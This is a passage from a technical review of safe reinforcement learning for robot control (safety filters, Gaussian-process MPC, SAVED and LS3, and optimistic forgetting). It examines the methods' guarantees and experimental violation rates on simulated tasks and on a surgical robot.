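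In the simulation, a car with six state variables learns to follow a winding path on a road whose edges lie 1 m from the centre. The filter plans 30 steps, or 3 s, ahead. Tightening the constraints lowers the nominal car's distance limit slightly, from 1 to 0.87 m, but lowers its maximum acceleration from 2 to 0.44 m/s². A learning algorithm without any safety mechanism adjusts the controller after each episode. Over the first 30 episodes, the unfiltered car repeatedly left the road, while Wabersich and colleagues report safe learning in every filtered episode. Across 100 repetitions, the filter made learning slightly slower and the final performance slightly worse.

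The paper reports no violation rate to compare with the permitted 2%. Its method for constructing the error set also assumes a linear system with unknown coefficients, but the simulated car is nonlinear. The simulation shows that the filter can work on such a car, but it doesn't test the probability in the theorem.

### Confidence bounds for the whole run

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, bound episode risk directly. They can do so because their system has no random disturbances:

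x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

The designer knows the rough model h, and the controller learns its remaining error g with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and large far from it.

The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the planner uses satisfies

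|μ − g| ≤ β σ

for each component of the state, at all times together. Koller and colleagues justify this with a known result for functions of limited complexity:

β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the complexity of g, λ describes the measurement noise, and γ measures how much the observations so far could reveal about g. Choosing a smaller δ for higher confidence raises β only slowly. The designer has to supply B in advance, and an underestimate invalidates the confidence bound.

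Starting from the current state, the planner uses the model to predict the next state and surrounds it with an ellipsoid large enough to cover both β σ and the error from treating a nonlinear model as linear. It then passes this ellipsoid through the model to get the next one, and so on for H steps (Koller and colleagues write T for this horizon). All ellipsoids must lie within the constraints, and the last must lie in a safe region where a given backup controller keeps the system within its limits. If the planner finds no new plan, it follows the previous one to its end and hands over to the backup controller.

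Koller and colleagues prove that the probability of even one violation is then at most δ, however long the system runs. The proof still holds when the controller replans from each new measurement, because δ covers the chance that the confidence bounds fail at any point in the run. If the bounds hold, every accepted plan is safe under the true dynamics, so replanning adds no further failure probability.

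The test of the scheme used a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. The cart starts at −2, has to reach 2.6 and must not pass 3.0, and the pole must not fall. Each setting had six repetitions of eight 50-step episodes. The controller combined a two-step safety plan with a longer plan for performance, and the two plans had to share their first action. The comparison controller had only the longer plan, with approximate chance constraints.

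| Steps in the performance plan | Failed episodes, chance constraints only | Failed episodes, with safety plan | Final cost, chance constraints only | Final cost, with safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over successful episodes only. With a short performance plan, the safe controller avoided failure but did the task badly. With a 15-step plan, its cost was close to that of the comparison controller, which failed in almost one in five episodes. Koller and colleagues attribute the comparison controller's failures with five steps to a lack of foresight. They attribute its failures with 15 steps to planning problems that had no solution, for which it had no fallback.

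These results don't confirm the theorem either. Koller and colleagues considered the theoretical β too cautious and set it to 2, which covers a single normally distributed prediction about 95% of the time but carries no guarantee for a whole run. The controller also changed after every episode as its model learned, so the 48 episodes in a setting didn't test a single controller. Even 48 successes in independent runs of one unchanged controller would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

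Caution also limited the useful length of the safety plan. In a separate test, Koller and colleagues had the controller explore the behaviour of a pendulum and measured how much information its observations provided. A four-step plan worked best. With one step, the pendulum could hardly leave the safe region, and with five, the ellipsoids grew so large that few plans passed the safety check.

### What an image classifier cannot supply

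Both schemes require the true state. Koller and colleagues assume that the planner knows it, although they describe how to allow for bounded measurement error. The Kalman-filter version of indirect feedback relaxes this requirement for linear systems, but it does not cover a cable observed by camera, because the image is not a linear function of the cable's position.

Both methods also need the constraints expressed as a flat-sided region in the coordinates of that state. Wabersich and colleagues subtract the error set from this region, and Koller and colleagues check that each ellipsoid fits inside it. A constraint classifier only scores a single latent state. The planner can't determine from a score of 0.9 whether a shift of 0.45 m, or its unknown equivalent in latent space, would violate the constraints.

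The filter's error bound requires the noise distribution, or at least its variance, and a limit on the model error. The Gaussian-process scheme's bound requires h, B and limits on how quickly the functions can change. Nobody has such figures for a network that predicts latent states from images, although methods such as SLS² can estimate error sets from held-out data.

Finally, the designer must provide a safe region and a backup controller that works there. Koller and colleagues derived this controller from the true equations of motion in both experiments. A safe-set classifier does not provide a controller that would keep the robot safe when it starts in a state the classifier accepts.

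If a designer had all of this and used a classifier only to draw the allowed region, the filter's theorem would hold for the region as drawn, even if that region contained an obstacle the classifier had missed.

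## SAVED, chance constraints checked by simulated rollouts

The safety filter and the Gaussian-process planner both need a designer to supply limits on the model's error in advance. SAVED, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues developed at Berkeley in 2019 and 2020, works without them. It learns the entire model from data, estimates the risk of a plan by simulating it many times, and replaces the sampled safe set with a learned approximation.

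*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes SAVED as a method in which the robot still measures its state directly and the user specifies the constraints on that state, so SAVED can test any predicted state exactly and needs no constraint classifier. The user also provides demonstrations of the task, which may be slow. The demonstrations matter because each step has a cost of 1 outside the goal region and 0 inside it, so short plans that don't reach the goal all have the same cost.

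### The learned model and the safe set

The model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each takes a state and an action and returns a normal distribution over the next state. The spread of this distribution represents the randomness of the system. The networks train on different random resamples of the recorded data, so their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce.

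A second ensemble of five networks estimates the terminal cost V(x), the cost of finishing the task from state x with the current controller. It first learns from the costs recorded in the demonstrations. Later updates move V(x) towards the cost of one step plus the estimate for the next state.

SAVED builds its safe set by storing the states of successful runs and fitting a density to them. Each stored state contributes a constant density within a radius α and none beyond it. SAVED accepts any state with positive density, meaning any within distance α of a stored state. The designer tunes α for each task.

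Distance to the stored states is a rough substitute for the ability to finish safely. In the example of the cart that has to stop at a wall, each state gives the cart's distance to the wall and its speed, and the stored states come from its slow first run. From (3,2), the cart can still brake and stop at the wall in two steps. From (1,2), it moves 2 m in the next step and hits the wall. Yet any α accepts both states or rejects both, because (3,2) is at distance 1 from the stored state (3,1) and (1,2) is at distance 1 from (1,1).

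After each run, SAVED retrains both ensembles on the recorded transitions, so even a failed run can improve the model. It adds the run's states to the safe set only if the run ended in the goal region.

### Two checks on each candidate plan

At each time step, the cross-entropy method proposes action sequences of length H. SAVED simulates each sequence several times through the ensemble and scores it by its average cost, including V at the last state. It discards a sequence in either of two cases:

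- More than a share 1 − β of the simulated rollouts violate a constraint at any step.
- Any rollout ends outside the safe set.

For example, with 20 rollouts and β = 0.8, a sequence may have up to four rollouts that hit an obstacle, but all 20 must end near a stored state. A rollout that violates a constraint at one step counts the same as one that violates it at five steps.

The first check estimates whether the whole plan satisfies a chance constraint with a permitted risk of 1 − β. SAVED estimates the plan's risk using the learned model, so the estimate combines random noise with disagreement between the networks. Each rollout uses the same network throughout. Suppose that the 20 rollouts are divided evenly among five networks, and that one network predicts a collision every time while the other four never do. Four rollouts then violate the constraint, which is exactly the 20% permitted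 at β = 0.8, so the plan passes. But the real system doesn't switch between networks, so if that one network is right, the plan leads to a collision every time.

If all five networks make the same mistake, the estimated risk can be zero for a plan that is certain to fail. The constraint test is exact, but it runs on predicted states that the real system may never reach. Even with a perfect model, a limited number of rollouts would leave sampling error in the risk estimate.

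The limit also applies to each new plan rather than to the whole episode, so controllers that satisfy the same chance constraint can have very different episode risks. Suppose an episode lasts 22 steps, each plan covers the next ten, and every plan has the full 20% risk allowed. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten steps and independent between steps, the episode risk would be about 39%. If it were all in the first step, the episode risk would exceed 99%. If it were always in later steps and the controller replanned to avoid it each time, the episode risk could be zero.

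### Guarantees that SAVED gives up

The induction that proves recursive feasibility for the exact scheme builds a new plan from the previous one by dropping the executed action and appending an action recorded from the plan's last state. This proof doesn't carry over to SAVED, because the system may not reach the state the previous plan predicted, and the plan's last state only has to be near a stored state. The action recorded at that stored state may therefore lead somewhere different when taken from the plan's last state.

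The first step of the induction requires every stored state to stay in the set, but SAVED can remove old ones because the controller may have lost the ability to finish the task from them as it improved. Even if an acceptable sequence exists, the cross-entropy method may not find it.

The proof that cost never rises assumes Q(x) is a cost the system actually achieved from x. A network's estimate V(x) can be too low, which makes a poor plan look good. SAVED leaves convergence and safety guarantees to future research.

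*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical sequel by the same lead researchers, shows how much such guarantees require. It proves results for nonlinear systems with random disturbances, provided that the designer knows the dynamics and that the disturbances come from a known distribution over a bounded set. As in the robust scheme for linear systems, the safe set contains every state that the controller could have reached, and each plan is a sequence of policies that must work under every allowed disturbance.

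Under these conditions, the system never violates a constraint and converges to the goal in probability, and its expected cost doesn't rise between runs from the same start. The goal region must be control-invariant under every disturbance. Any existing controller the designer starts with must satisfy the constraints under every disturbance and reach the goal.

The sequel also relaxes the assumption that all runs start in the same state. A run may start in any state from which some H-step plan is certain to end in the safe set. To find such states, the controller makes short excursions from the set that return to it under every allowed disturbance.

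Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the exact planning problem as typically intractable, so their practical version also relies on samples. A set built from states visited on successful runs leaves out states that other disturbances would have led to.

### Simulated benchmarks

Thananjeyan reports tests on six simulated tasks and one physical task. In four of the simulations, a point mass moving in the plane has to reach a region around the origin despite drag and random noise. In the first of these, the mass starts 100 units away in open space, and the other three add obstacles. In the fifth simulation, a robot arm reaches for a fixed point, and in the sixth, an arm picks up a block and carries it to a target. The two arm tasks have no constraints, so they test only learning.

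| Task | Demonstrations | Average cost of demonstrations | Radius α | Planning horizon H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in open space | 50 | 73.9 | 3 | 15 |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 50 | 67.9 | 3 | 15 |
| Navigation with a channel through the obstacle | 50 | 67.9 | 3 | 15 |
| Navigation to a goal enclosed except for a channel | 100 | 78.3 | 3 | 15 |
| Reaching | 20 | 94.6 | 15 | 25 |
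| Pick and place | 100 | 34.4 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Knot-tying on the physical robot | 100 | 34.4 | 0.05 | 10 |

Each algorithm learned every task three times from the same demonstrations. A violation ended the episode and counted as a complete failure, with the maximum cost T. An episode counted as a success only if the system reached the goal region and stayed there until the end.

In the navigation tasks with obstacles, SAVED used β = 1, so a single violating rollout was enough to discard a plan. It never violated a constraint in 900 training episodes (three tasks, each repeated three times for 100 episodes), which suggests an average risk per episode below about 0.3%. But as in the Gaussian-process tests, the controller changed after every episode, so this figure doesn't bound the risk of any single controller. The simulated system was also easy to model, with four state variables and noise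 of constant size.

SAVED succeeded more often than every other reinforcement-learning method that received the same sparse cost. The closest comparison was PETSfD, a planner with the same kind of ensemble but no safe set or learned terminal cost. It planned 25 to 35 steps ahead in the navigation tasks but never completed one in 100 episodes. A version of PETSfD whose cost was the distance to the goal did better than SAVED in open space and in the task with a channel through the obstacle. That cost is misleading when an obstacle blocks the direct route, and SAVED learned faster in the other two tasks.

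Two model-free algorithms, which learn a policy without a model of the system, also never completed a navigation task in the first 100 episodes, although they mostly satisfied the constraints. After 10,000 episodes, their best costs were comparable to those SAVED reached within 100. In the reaching and pick-and-place tasks, they eventually did better than SAVED.

To measure the effect of the safe set, the researchers removed that check and kept everything else. In navigation, the controller could still complete the tasks but succeeded much less often, especially with obstacles. In pick and place, learning became less stable. In the reaching task, the check didn't improve results, which Thananjeyan attributes to the simplicity of the task. The large radius may also have mattered. If seven joint angles each differ by 2 radians from those of a stored state, the distance is 5.3, well within the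 radius of 15, so the check may have rejected very little.

### Knot-tying on a surgical robot

The physical test was to tie a knot faster than in the demonstrations. It used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms move rather imprecisely. To tie the knot, one arm wraps a thread around the other arm, which then grasps the end of the thread and pulls it through. SAVED controlled only the wrapping arm, while the other followed a fixed program.

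The state contained only the positions of the instrument tips, so the model didn't represent the thread. For safety, the wrapping arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths and could move at most 1 cm per step. These limits protect the arms and preserve the shape of a motion known to tie a knot, but they don't directly test whether the thread slips or catches.

SAVED planned ten steps ahead with β = 0.8. It succeeded in over 75% of the first 50 training episodes, which took about an hour, and violated the constraint only occasionally. PETSfD rarely violated the constraint but almost never tied a knot, and the model-free algorithm almost always violated it and never finished. The PETSfD result shows why violation rates should be read alongside success rates, since a robot can satisfy the constraint without completing the task.

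After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials. The average cost was 21.9, compared with about 34 for the demonstrations, and the slowest trial had a cost of 25. A constraint violation would have ended a trial early, so none of the 20 trials had one. At 95% confidence, 20 independent successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

Neither result verifies the 80% level, because that level applies to ten-step plans in the learned model and the trials measured whole episodes on the real robot. The robot's actual risk could be much lower than permitted if the best plans usually stayed near the middle of the allowed tube, or much higher if the model was wrong near the tube's edge.

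### Why distance to stored states scales badly

Thananjeyan considers the density estimate reasonable for these experiments because the states had few dimensions, at most about 17. In higher dimensions, stored states cover much less of the region around them. Halving α multiplies the number of stored states needed to cover a region by about 2 for each dimension, which is a factor of 16 for the four navigation variables and over 16,000 for the 14 joint positions and velocities of the reaching arm. Keeping α large avoids the need for so many stored states, but the set then includes more states from which the system can't finish safely.

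Camera images add a different problem, because the distance between two images is a poor measure of their difference in risk. A small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, each of which might range from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 then moves it a distance of 5.5. Turning eight pixels from black to white moves it only 4.9, although those pixels could show the end of a cable touching an obstacle. With a radius large enough to tolerate the change in lighting, the collision would also count as close to a safe state.

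Thananjeyan suggests other ways to estimate density in high dimensions. Wilcox and colleagues instead compress the image, then train a classifier to recognise states from successful runs.

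## LS3, two safety classifiers planning from camera images

Latent Space Safe Sets, or LS3, applies SAVED's approach to a robot that sees only camera images. Its predicted states are latent states, which have no position to compare with an obstacle, so Wilcox and colleagues train one network to detect violations and another to identify states in the safe set.

### Six learned components

Training starts with recordings that the user supplies. Some must show the task succeeding and others violations, because a constraint classifier can't learn what a violation looks like from successful runs alone. To record violations in the simulated navigation and arm tasks, Wilcox and colleagues wrote controllers that steer straight at the obstacle.

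| Component | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A latent state of 32 numbers for a 64 × 64 colour image | Recorded images |
| Dynamics model | A distribution over the next latent state, given an action | Recorded transitions |
| Value function | The expected discounted reward from a latent state onward | In simulation, demonstrations and the robot's own runs |
| Goal classifier | Whether the task is complete | Final states of successful runs, and other states |
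| Constraint classifier | The probability that a state violates a constraint | Recorded violations, and states without one |
| Safe-set classifier | A score for membership in the safe set | All recorded states, with a label for whether the run succeeded |

The encoder learns together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the latent state. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, plus a very small penalty that keeps latent states close to a standard normal distribution. This makes the encoder good at reproducing pixels, but it can still lose details that matter for safety. In the earlier example, eight pixels showed a cable touching an obstacle. Losing those pixels would add 24 to the squared error, less than the 31 added by ignoring a slight change in lighting. If the encoder maps a touching cable and a narrow gap to the same latent state, no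 classifier that takes the latent state as input can distinguish them.

The encoder stays fixed once the robot starts to act. The other five components train again on all the data after every ten episodes in simulation, and after every five on the physical robot.

Like SAVED, LS3 uses an ensemble of networks as its dynamics model, but each rollout switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, a method called TS-1, instead of keeping the same one throughout. This can hide a persistent disagreement between the networks. Suppose one of five networks predicts a sideways drift that causes a collision only if it continues for four steps. Under SAVED's rule, a fifth of the rollouts would collide. Under TS-1, a rollout has a 1 in 625 chance of using that network four times in a row, so 20 rollouts would have only about a 3% chance of including a collision.

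### The planning problem

At time t, the encoder turns the current image into a latent state z(t). Let g be the output of the goal classifier and V the value function. The planner looks for the actions u(t), …, u(t+H−1) that maximise the expected value of

g(z(t+1)) + … + g(z(t+H−1)) + V(z(t+H))

subject to two chance constraints:

P(z(t+H) is in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δS

P(z(t+k) violates a constraint) ≤ δC, for each k from 0 to H−1.

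For most of an episode, the goal lies far beyond the end of any plan, so the goal classifier returns about zero for every candidate. The planner therefore ranks the candidates by V.

As written, the limit on violations applies through step H−1, so the last predicted state only has to pass the safe-set check. That would be enough if the safe set were exact, since stored states come from runs that satisfied the constraints. But LS3 learns the safe set, so the check on the last state depends on a single network.

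In the simulated tasks, the cross-entropy method starts each search by sampling actions uniformly from the whole range. On the physical robot, it samples 70% of its first candidates from the distribution it found for the previous plan, because good actions change little from one step to the next.

### One symbol for two quantities

In the two chance constraints, δS and δC are tolerated probabilities. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues also use them as cut-offs for classifier scores. They define the learned safe set as all latent states with a score of at least δS. On the project page for *Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)*, they describe δC and δS as thresholds that control whether the robot treats a predicted state as a violation or as part of the safe set.

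The two meanings of δC, which was 0.2 in every task, can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose all 20 rollouts have a violation score of 0.3 at some step. If 0.2 is the cut-off for the score, every rollout counts as a violation and the planner rejects the sequence. If 0.2 is the tolerated share of rollouts, and a state counts as a violation only when its score exceeds 0.5, no rollout counts as a violation and the sequence passes.

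The two meanings of δS also have opposite effects on how strict the constraint is. Raising δS shrinks the set if it is a cut-off, but lowers the share of rollouts that must end in the set if it is a tolerated probability. In most tasks δS was 0.8, so a state needs a score of 0.8 to belong to the set, but only 1 − 0.8 = 20% of the rollouts, or 4 out of 20, must end there. In the experiments, higher values restricted exploration more effectively, so the cut-off seems to be the meaning that mattered in practice.

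Setting δC = 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily limit the probability of a violation to 20%, even inside the learned model. A score of 0.2 equals a 20% probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, which Wilcox and colleagues did not test.

### Training the safe-set classifier on its own output

The simplest safe-set classifier would learn to output 1 for states from successful runs and 0 for all others. This would mislabel good states from failed runs. If a robot followed a good route for 80 steps and then made one mistake, all 80 earlier states would get the label 0.

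Wilcox and colleagues reduce this bias with a recursive target. If a state leads to a safe state, it is probably safe too, so the classifier learns to predict

max(1 if the state is in the sampled safe set, γ × score of the next state).

The next state's score comes from the classifier itself. Training alternates between computing targets with the current network and fitting the network to them. The factor γ here is separate from the value function's discount of 0.99.

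For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a failed run passed through the safe set. The states one, two and three steps before it entered the set have targets of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With a cut-off of 0.8, the planner accepts the states one and two steps away and rejects the one three steps away.

The recursion also changes scores where successful and failed runs overlap. Suppose that half of the runs along some stretch of the route failed later. A plain classifier would settle at a score of 0.5, and the planner would avoid the stretch. Under the recursive target, visits from successful runs still have the target 1, but visits from failed runs now have 0.9 times the next score. If the score f is about the same along the whole stretch, then

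f = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × f,

which gives f = 0.91, and the planner accepts the stretch. This is right if the failures came from later mistakes that the robot can avoid. If half of all attempts from there fail whatever the robot does, a score of 0.91 is far too optimistic. The score mixes distance from the set with the frequency of success, so it is not the probability of finishing the task.

It also differs from membership in a control-invariant set, which requires only one good action. The classifier averages over the actions in the recordings, so a state where the robot mostly acted badly gets a low score even if a better action was available.

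The factor γ has to be below 1 to handle states the system cannot leave. In the simulations, a violation freezes the system until the episode ends, so the next state is the same as the current one. The training target for that state's score is then γ times the score itself, and repeated training drives the score to zero. With γ = 1, any score would satisfy the equation, and the classifier could keep giving a crashed state a high score.

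Wilcox and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for pushing blocks and routing a cable, but only 0.3 for the navigation and reacher tasks. With γ = 0.3, a state one step from the set has a target of 0.3, far below either cut-off, so the recursion hardly extends the set outward. It still raises scores where runs overlap, from 0.5 to 0.59 in the example above.

### Lowering the bar when no plan passes

LS3 lacks the recursive feasibility of the exact scheme, so its planner can easily be left with no acceptable plan. At each round of the cross-entropy method, the planner checks whether at least one candidate satisfies the safe-set constraint. If none does, it multiplies the cut-off, δS, by 0.8 and restarts the search. The cut-off falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and so on. Wilcox and colleagues give no lower limit.

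With γ = 0.9, a cut-off of 0.8 accepts states up to two steps from the set. Reducing the cut-off once extends this to four steps, and reducing it again extends it to six. The check is hardest to meet when the robot has drifted away from familiar states or the classifier no longer recognises them, so it loosens in those cases.

The rule makes some sense. Each reduction is only 20%, so the cut-off at which a plan first passes is still at least about 80% of the best candidate's score. The planner therefore chooses among plans that look nearly as safe as the safest it found. But the standard is relative, so if every reachable state is dangerous, the least dangerous plans still pass and the planner picks among them by reward. The controller then acts as it would on an ordinary step, without alerting a supervisor or switching to a cautious action such as braking.

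How much this matters depends on how often the cut-off drops, which Wilcox and colleagues do not report. Their violation rates combine steps that used the intended cut-off with steps that used a lower one.

### Violations and success in simulation

Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks, each with ten repetitions:

- In navigation, a point moves around a large obstacle to a goal 120 units away, with random noise at every step. The recordings contained 50 successful runs and 50 with violations.
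- In the reacher task, a two-joint arm brings its tip to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. A single image doesn't show speed, so the networks receive several consecutive frames. The recordings were the same as in navigation plus 100 short random runs.
- In sequential pushing, a robot pushes three blocks forward on a table without pushing any of them off. This task needed 500 successful runs and 300 random or violating ones.

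The LS3 paper compares LS3 with three algorithms that learn a policy directly, without a safe set. SACfD first imitates the demonstrations and then learns by trial and error, with a penalty for violations. SACfD+RRL adds Recovery RL, which uses recorded violations to learn a separate recovery policy. AWAC learns first from all the recorded data and then from new runs.

A violation freezes the system, so an episode can contain at most one. The rates below therefore give the share of training episodes with a violation.

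| Method | Navigation, violations | Reacher, violations | Reacher, success | Pushing, violations | Pushing, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 0.5% | 10.2% | 87.0% | 10.7% | 64.8% |
| LS3 without the safe set | 1.9% | 24.7% | 73.6% | 12.2% | 36.6% |
| SACfD | 0.6% | 14.6% | 50.2% | 3.3% | 42.5% |
| SACfD+RRL | 0.1% | 14.2% | 47.3% | 5.4% | 46.6% |
| AWAC | 10.4% | 39.8% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 0.6% |

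In navigation, LS3 succeeded in 98.8% of episodes, compared with 81.8% without the safe set and 31.2% for AWAC. It learned each task within 250 episodes, faster than the other methods, although both versions of SACfD eventually reached similar rewards.

SACfD and SACfD+RRL were sometimes safer than LS3. In pushing, SACfD violated the constraint less than a third as often as LS3, and SACfD+RRL about half as often. In navigation, SACfD+RRL had the lowest rate. The navigation rates for LS3 and SACfD, 0.6% and 0.5%, are too close to tell apart given standard errors of 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, although Wilcox and colleagues write that SACfD violated the constraint less often.

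Their explanation is that the two baselines completed the tasks less often, so they rarely got far enough to risk violating the constraint. This is plausible, since a robot that never reaches the blocks can't push one off the table. In pushing, SACfD neither succeeded nor violated the constraint in 54% of episodes, compared with about 25% for LS3.

Lack of progress does not explain the whole difference, though. If it were the only reason for the lower violation rates, the methods should have similar numbers of violations per completed task. Instead, LS3 has about 17 violations per 100 completed tasks, SACfD+RRL has 12 and SACfD has 8. LS3 does better on this measure in the reacher task, with 12 violations per 100 completed tasks against about 30 for each baseline.

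For the comparison with SACfD, Wilcox and colleagues tried five penalties for a violation and kept the one that performed best. Larger penalties made performance worse without significantly reducing violations. They think the robot already loses so much reward when the system is frozen that a further penalty adds little.

### Why a rate below 20% confirms no guarantee

All three violation rates for LS3 are below the nominal δC of 0.2, but this does not necessarily mean that the method kept episode risk within its limit.

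But the planner applies δC to each predicted state, not to the whole episode of 100 to 150 steps. If every executed step carried a 20% risk, a violation during the episode would be almost certain. Episode violation rates of 0.5% to 11% mean that typical steps were far safer than the constraint requires, which may be because the shortest safe path passes close to an obstacle for only a few steps.

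The baseline SACfD has no chance constraint, but its violation rate also stayed below 20% in all three tasks. Even without one, a low rate can come from an easy task, good demonstrations or a robot that makes little progress.

As in the SAVED tests, the controller kept changing during training, so these averages don't bound the risk of the final version. An average of 10% could come from a controller that violated the constraint in 30% of early episodes and almost never later, or from one that stayed at 10% throughout.

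If δC worked as a probability limit, the measured violation rate should stay below it for every value, including small ones such as 0.01. Wilcox and colleagues varied δC in the pushing task and found that lower values generally led to fewer violations, while removing the constraint led to more. The constraint classifier therefore reduces violations, and δC adjusts how cautious the robot is. These results don't show that a particular value of δC produces a particular violation rate.

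### What the safe set contributes

Removing the safe-set constraint while keeping the constraint classifier raised violations from 0.5% to 1.9% in navigation and from 10.2% to 24.7% in the reacher task. In pushing, the rise from 10.7% to 12.2% is within the standard errors, but success fell from 64.8% to 36.6%, so in that task the safe set mainly kept the robot on a route that leads to the goal.

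Wilcox and colleagues also trained a plain safe-set classifier without the recursive target. It worked about as well as the recursive version in navigation, but the robot learned much more slowly in the reacher task and did significantly worse in pushing. Pushing is the longest of the three tasks, and a run can push two blocks correctly and fail on the third, so plain labels would mark a lot of good behaviour as unsafe.

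The LS3 paper also varies the cut-off δS and the horizon H in the pushing task. With a low δS, the robot couldn't complete the task after training on the recordings alone, because the safe set hardly guided it. Higher values were more successful overall, but when δS was too high, the planner steered towards places where the classifier's estimate happened to peak.

With a horizon of one step, the robot had to stay within the learned set. It learned quickly but soon stopped improving, because it couldn't try anything that took more than one step to return from. With a long horizon, a plan could leave the set for several steps as long as the model predicted a return, but these predictions became unreliable and the robot no longer completed the task consistently. A horizon of three steps gave the best balance. In the car example from the beginning, a longer horizon could only help because the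 model was exact, but here it also makes the safety check depend on predictions further ahead.

### Routing a cable

In the physical test, the da Vinci surgical robot that had tied knots with SAVED had to guide a cable past an obstacle. The robot planned five steps ahead. Wilcox and colleagues doubled the number of candidate sequences to 2,000 for this task.

The 420 demonstrations carried the cable well clear of the obstacle, so they were safe but slow. Another 150 runs followed a demonstration for a random time and then continued with random actions. The networks received images in which the cable was already separated from the background, which avoids much of the problem with lighting and small details. To train the encoder, Wilcox and colleagues expanded the set of recorded images to more than 100,000 by shifting and distorting them.

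LS3 soon completed the task faster than the demonstrations. SACfD and SACfD+RRL failed to learn it and violated the constraint more often, unlike in the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that predicting from images how a cable bends and collides is too hard for methods that don't use earlier successes to guide exploration.

With only three repetitions, the evidence on rare failures is weak. The system also used colour to detect whether the cable had hit the obstacle, and both the training labels and the reported violation rates depend on that check. Any contact it missed would have been recorded as a safe state.

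### When the safe set shrinks to nothing

Because the safe-set classifier is retrained on the robot's own runs, early failures can make it worse. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, studied this with a controller that uses the same equations as LS3 and nearly the same settings. They varied the number of demonstrations in three image-based navigation tasks. In SimplePointBot, the robot moves around a block by setting its speed. In Bottleneck, it passes through a narrow pipe between two chambers. SimpleVelocityBot resembles SimplePointBot, but the robot sets its acceleration.

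With fewer than 125 demonstrations in SimplePointBot, or fewer than 50 in Bottleneck, the robot never learned to reach the goal and stayed near its starting position. In SimpleVelocityBot, no number of demonstrations produced a reliable controller. One likely reason is that its networks received a single image at a time, which shows the robot's position but not its speed. As the car example showed, a position that is safe at one speed can make failure unavoidable at another.

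Quessy and colleagues explain the failure as a feedback loop. A controller with few demonstrations often misses the goal, and each miss adds a failed run to the data, which shrinks the safe set and the value function. Exploring then appears worse than staying put, so the robot stays at the start. That episode also fails and adds nothing to the set of successful states. After 50 updates in SimplePointBot, the safe set was effectively empty.

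The recursive target shows why the number of demonstrations matters so much. Suppose the robot has 50 successful demonstrations of a route, then follows that route 50 times and misses the goal each time. Half of the visits to the route then belong to failed runs. With γ = 0.3, the value Quessy and colleagues used, the score along the route falls to about 0.59, well below the cut-off of 0.8. With 125 demonstrations, it falls only to 0.78. With 50 demonstrations and γ = 0.9, the score would stay at 0.91, so a larger γ might prevent some of these collapses, though Quessy and colleagues did not test that.

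Lowering the cut-off δS doesn't solve the problem. If scores are low everywhere, the planner reduces δS until some plan passes, but the first plans to pass end where the score is highest, which may well be near the start.

The threshold of 125 demonstrations probably does not apply generally. Wilcox and colleagues succeeded in 98.8% of episodes on a very similar navigation task with 50 successful runs and 50 violating ones. One difference is that they retrained the networks after every ten episodes, whereas Quessy and colleagues' printed algorithm retrains them after every episode, so a few early failures could affect the networks sooner.

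### Forgetting failures on purpose

To break the loop, Quessy and colleagues propose optimistic forgetting. If the normalised return over the last 25 episodes is below 0.5, the controller deletes all 25 from the data. The original demonstrations stay, so the safe set keeps its shape and the robot can try again.

With this change, the robot learned SimplePointBot from as few as 25 demonstrations and learned to reach the goal in SimpleVelocityBot from 125. The safe set grew during training instead of disappearing. Quessy and colleagues chose the values 25 and 0.5 without much tuning and expect that better ones exist.

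Deleting these episodes also discards evidence about real hazards. Suppose 100 runs pass through the same place in four blocks of 25, with 20, 20, 10 and 10 successes. The true success rate is 60%. If the controller deletes the two poor blocks, 40 successes remain out of 50 runs, and the apparent rate is 80%. A plain classifier's score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and reach the cut-off, although the place is as dangerous as before.

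All the networks train on the same data, so deleting failed runs also deprives the constraint classifier of examples of violations and the dynamics model of transitions near obstacles. A designer could still cure the collapse by deleting failed runs only for the safe-set classifier and the value function, and keeping every recorded violation for the constraint classifier.

The networks do train on each failed episode before the controller deletes it, so they may remember some of what they learned from it for a while. Research on other kinds of learning agents suggests that they can later forget it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents tend to return to catastrophic states periodically, once a new policy has made them forget those states. Their remedy is a separate network that predicts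 imminent catastrophe, with a penalty for the agent when it gets close. This network has a similar purpose to a constraint classifier.

*Trial without Error* (2017) describes the same effect in the video game Pong. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. These agents had no planner or explicit safety check, so the rates don't carry over to LS3. But the agents forgot even though nobody had deliberately deleted their failures.

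Quessy and colleagues also tried to improve the demonstrations. They let an exploring agent generate 200 runs, half of which reached the goal and half violated the constraint, and compared them with 200 runs from hand-written controllers. For this test the controller received the robot's position instead of images. It learned more slowly from the generated runs, partly because the exploring agent reached the goal but had trouble stopping there. After 50 episodes, however, its safe set was larger than with the hand-written demonstrations. Quessy and colleagues expect the greater variety of the generated runs to make exploration safer, because those runs include more ways to fail.

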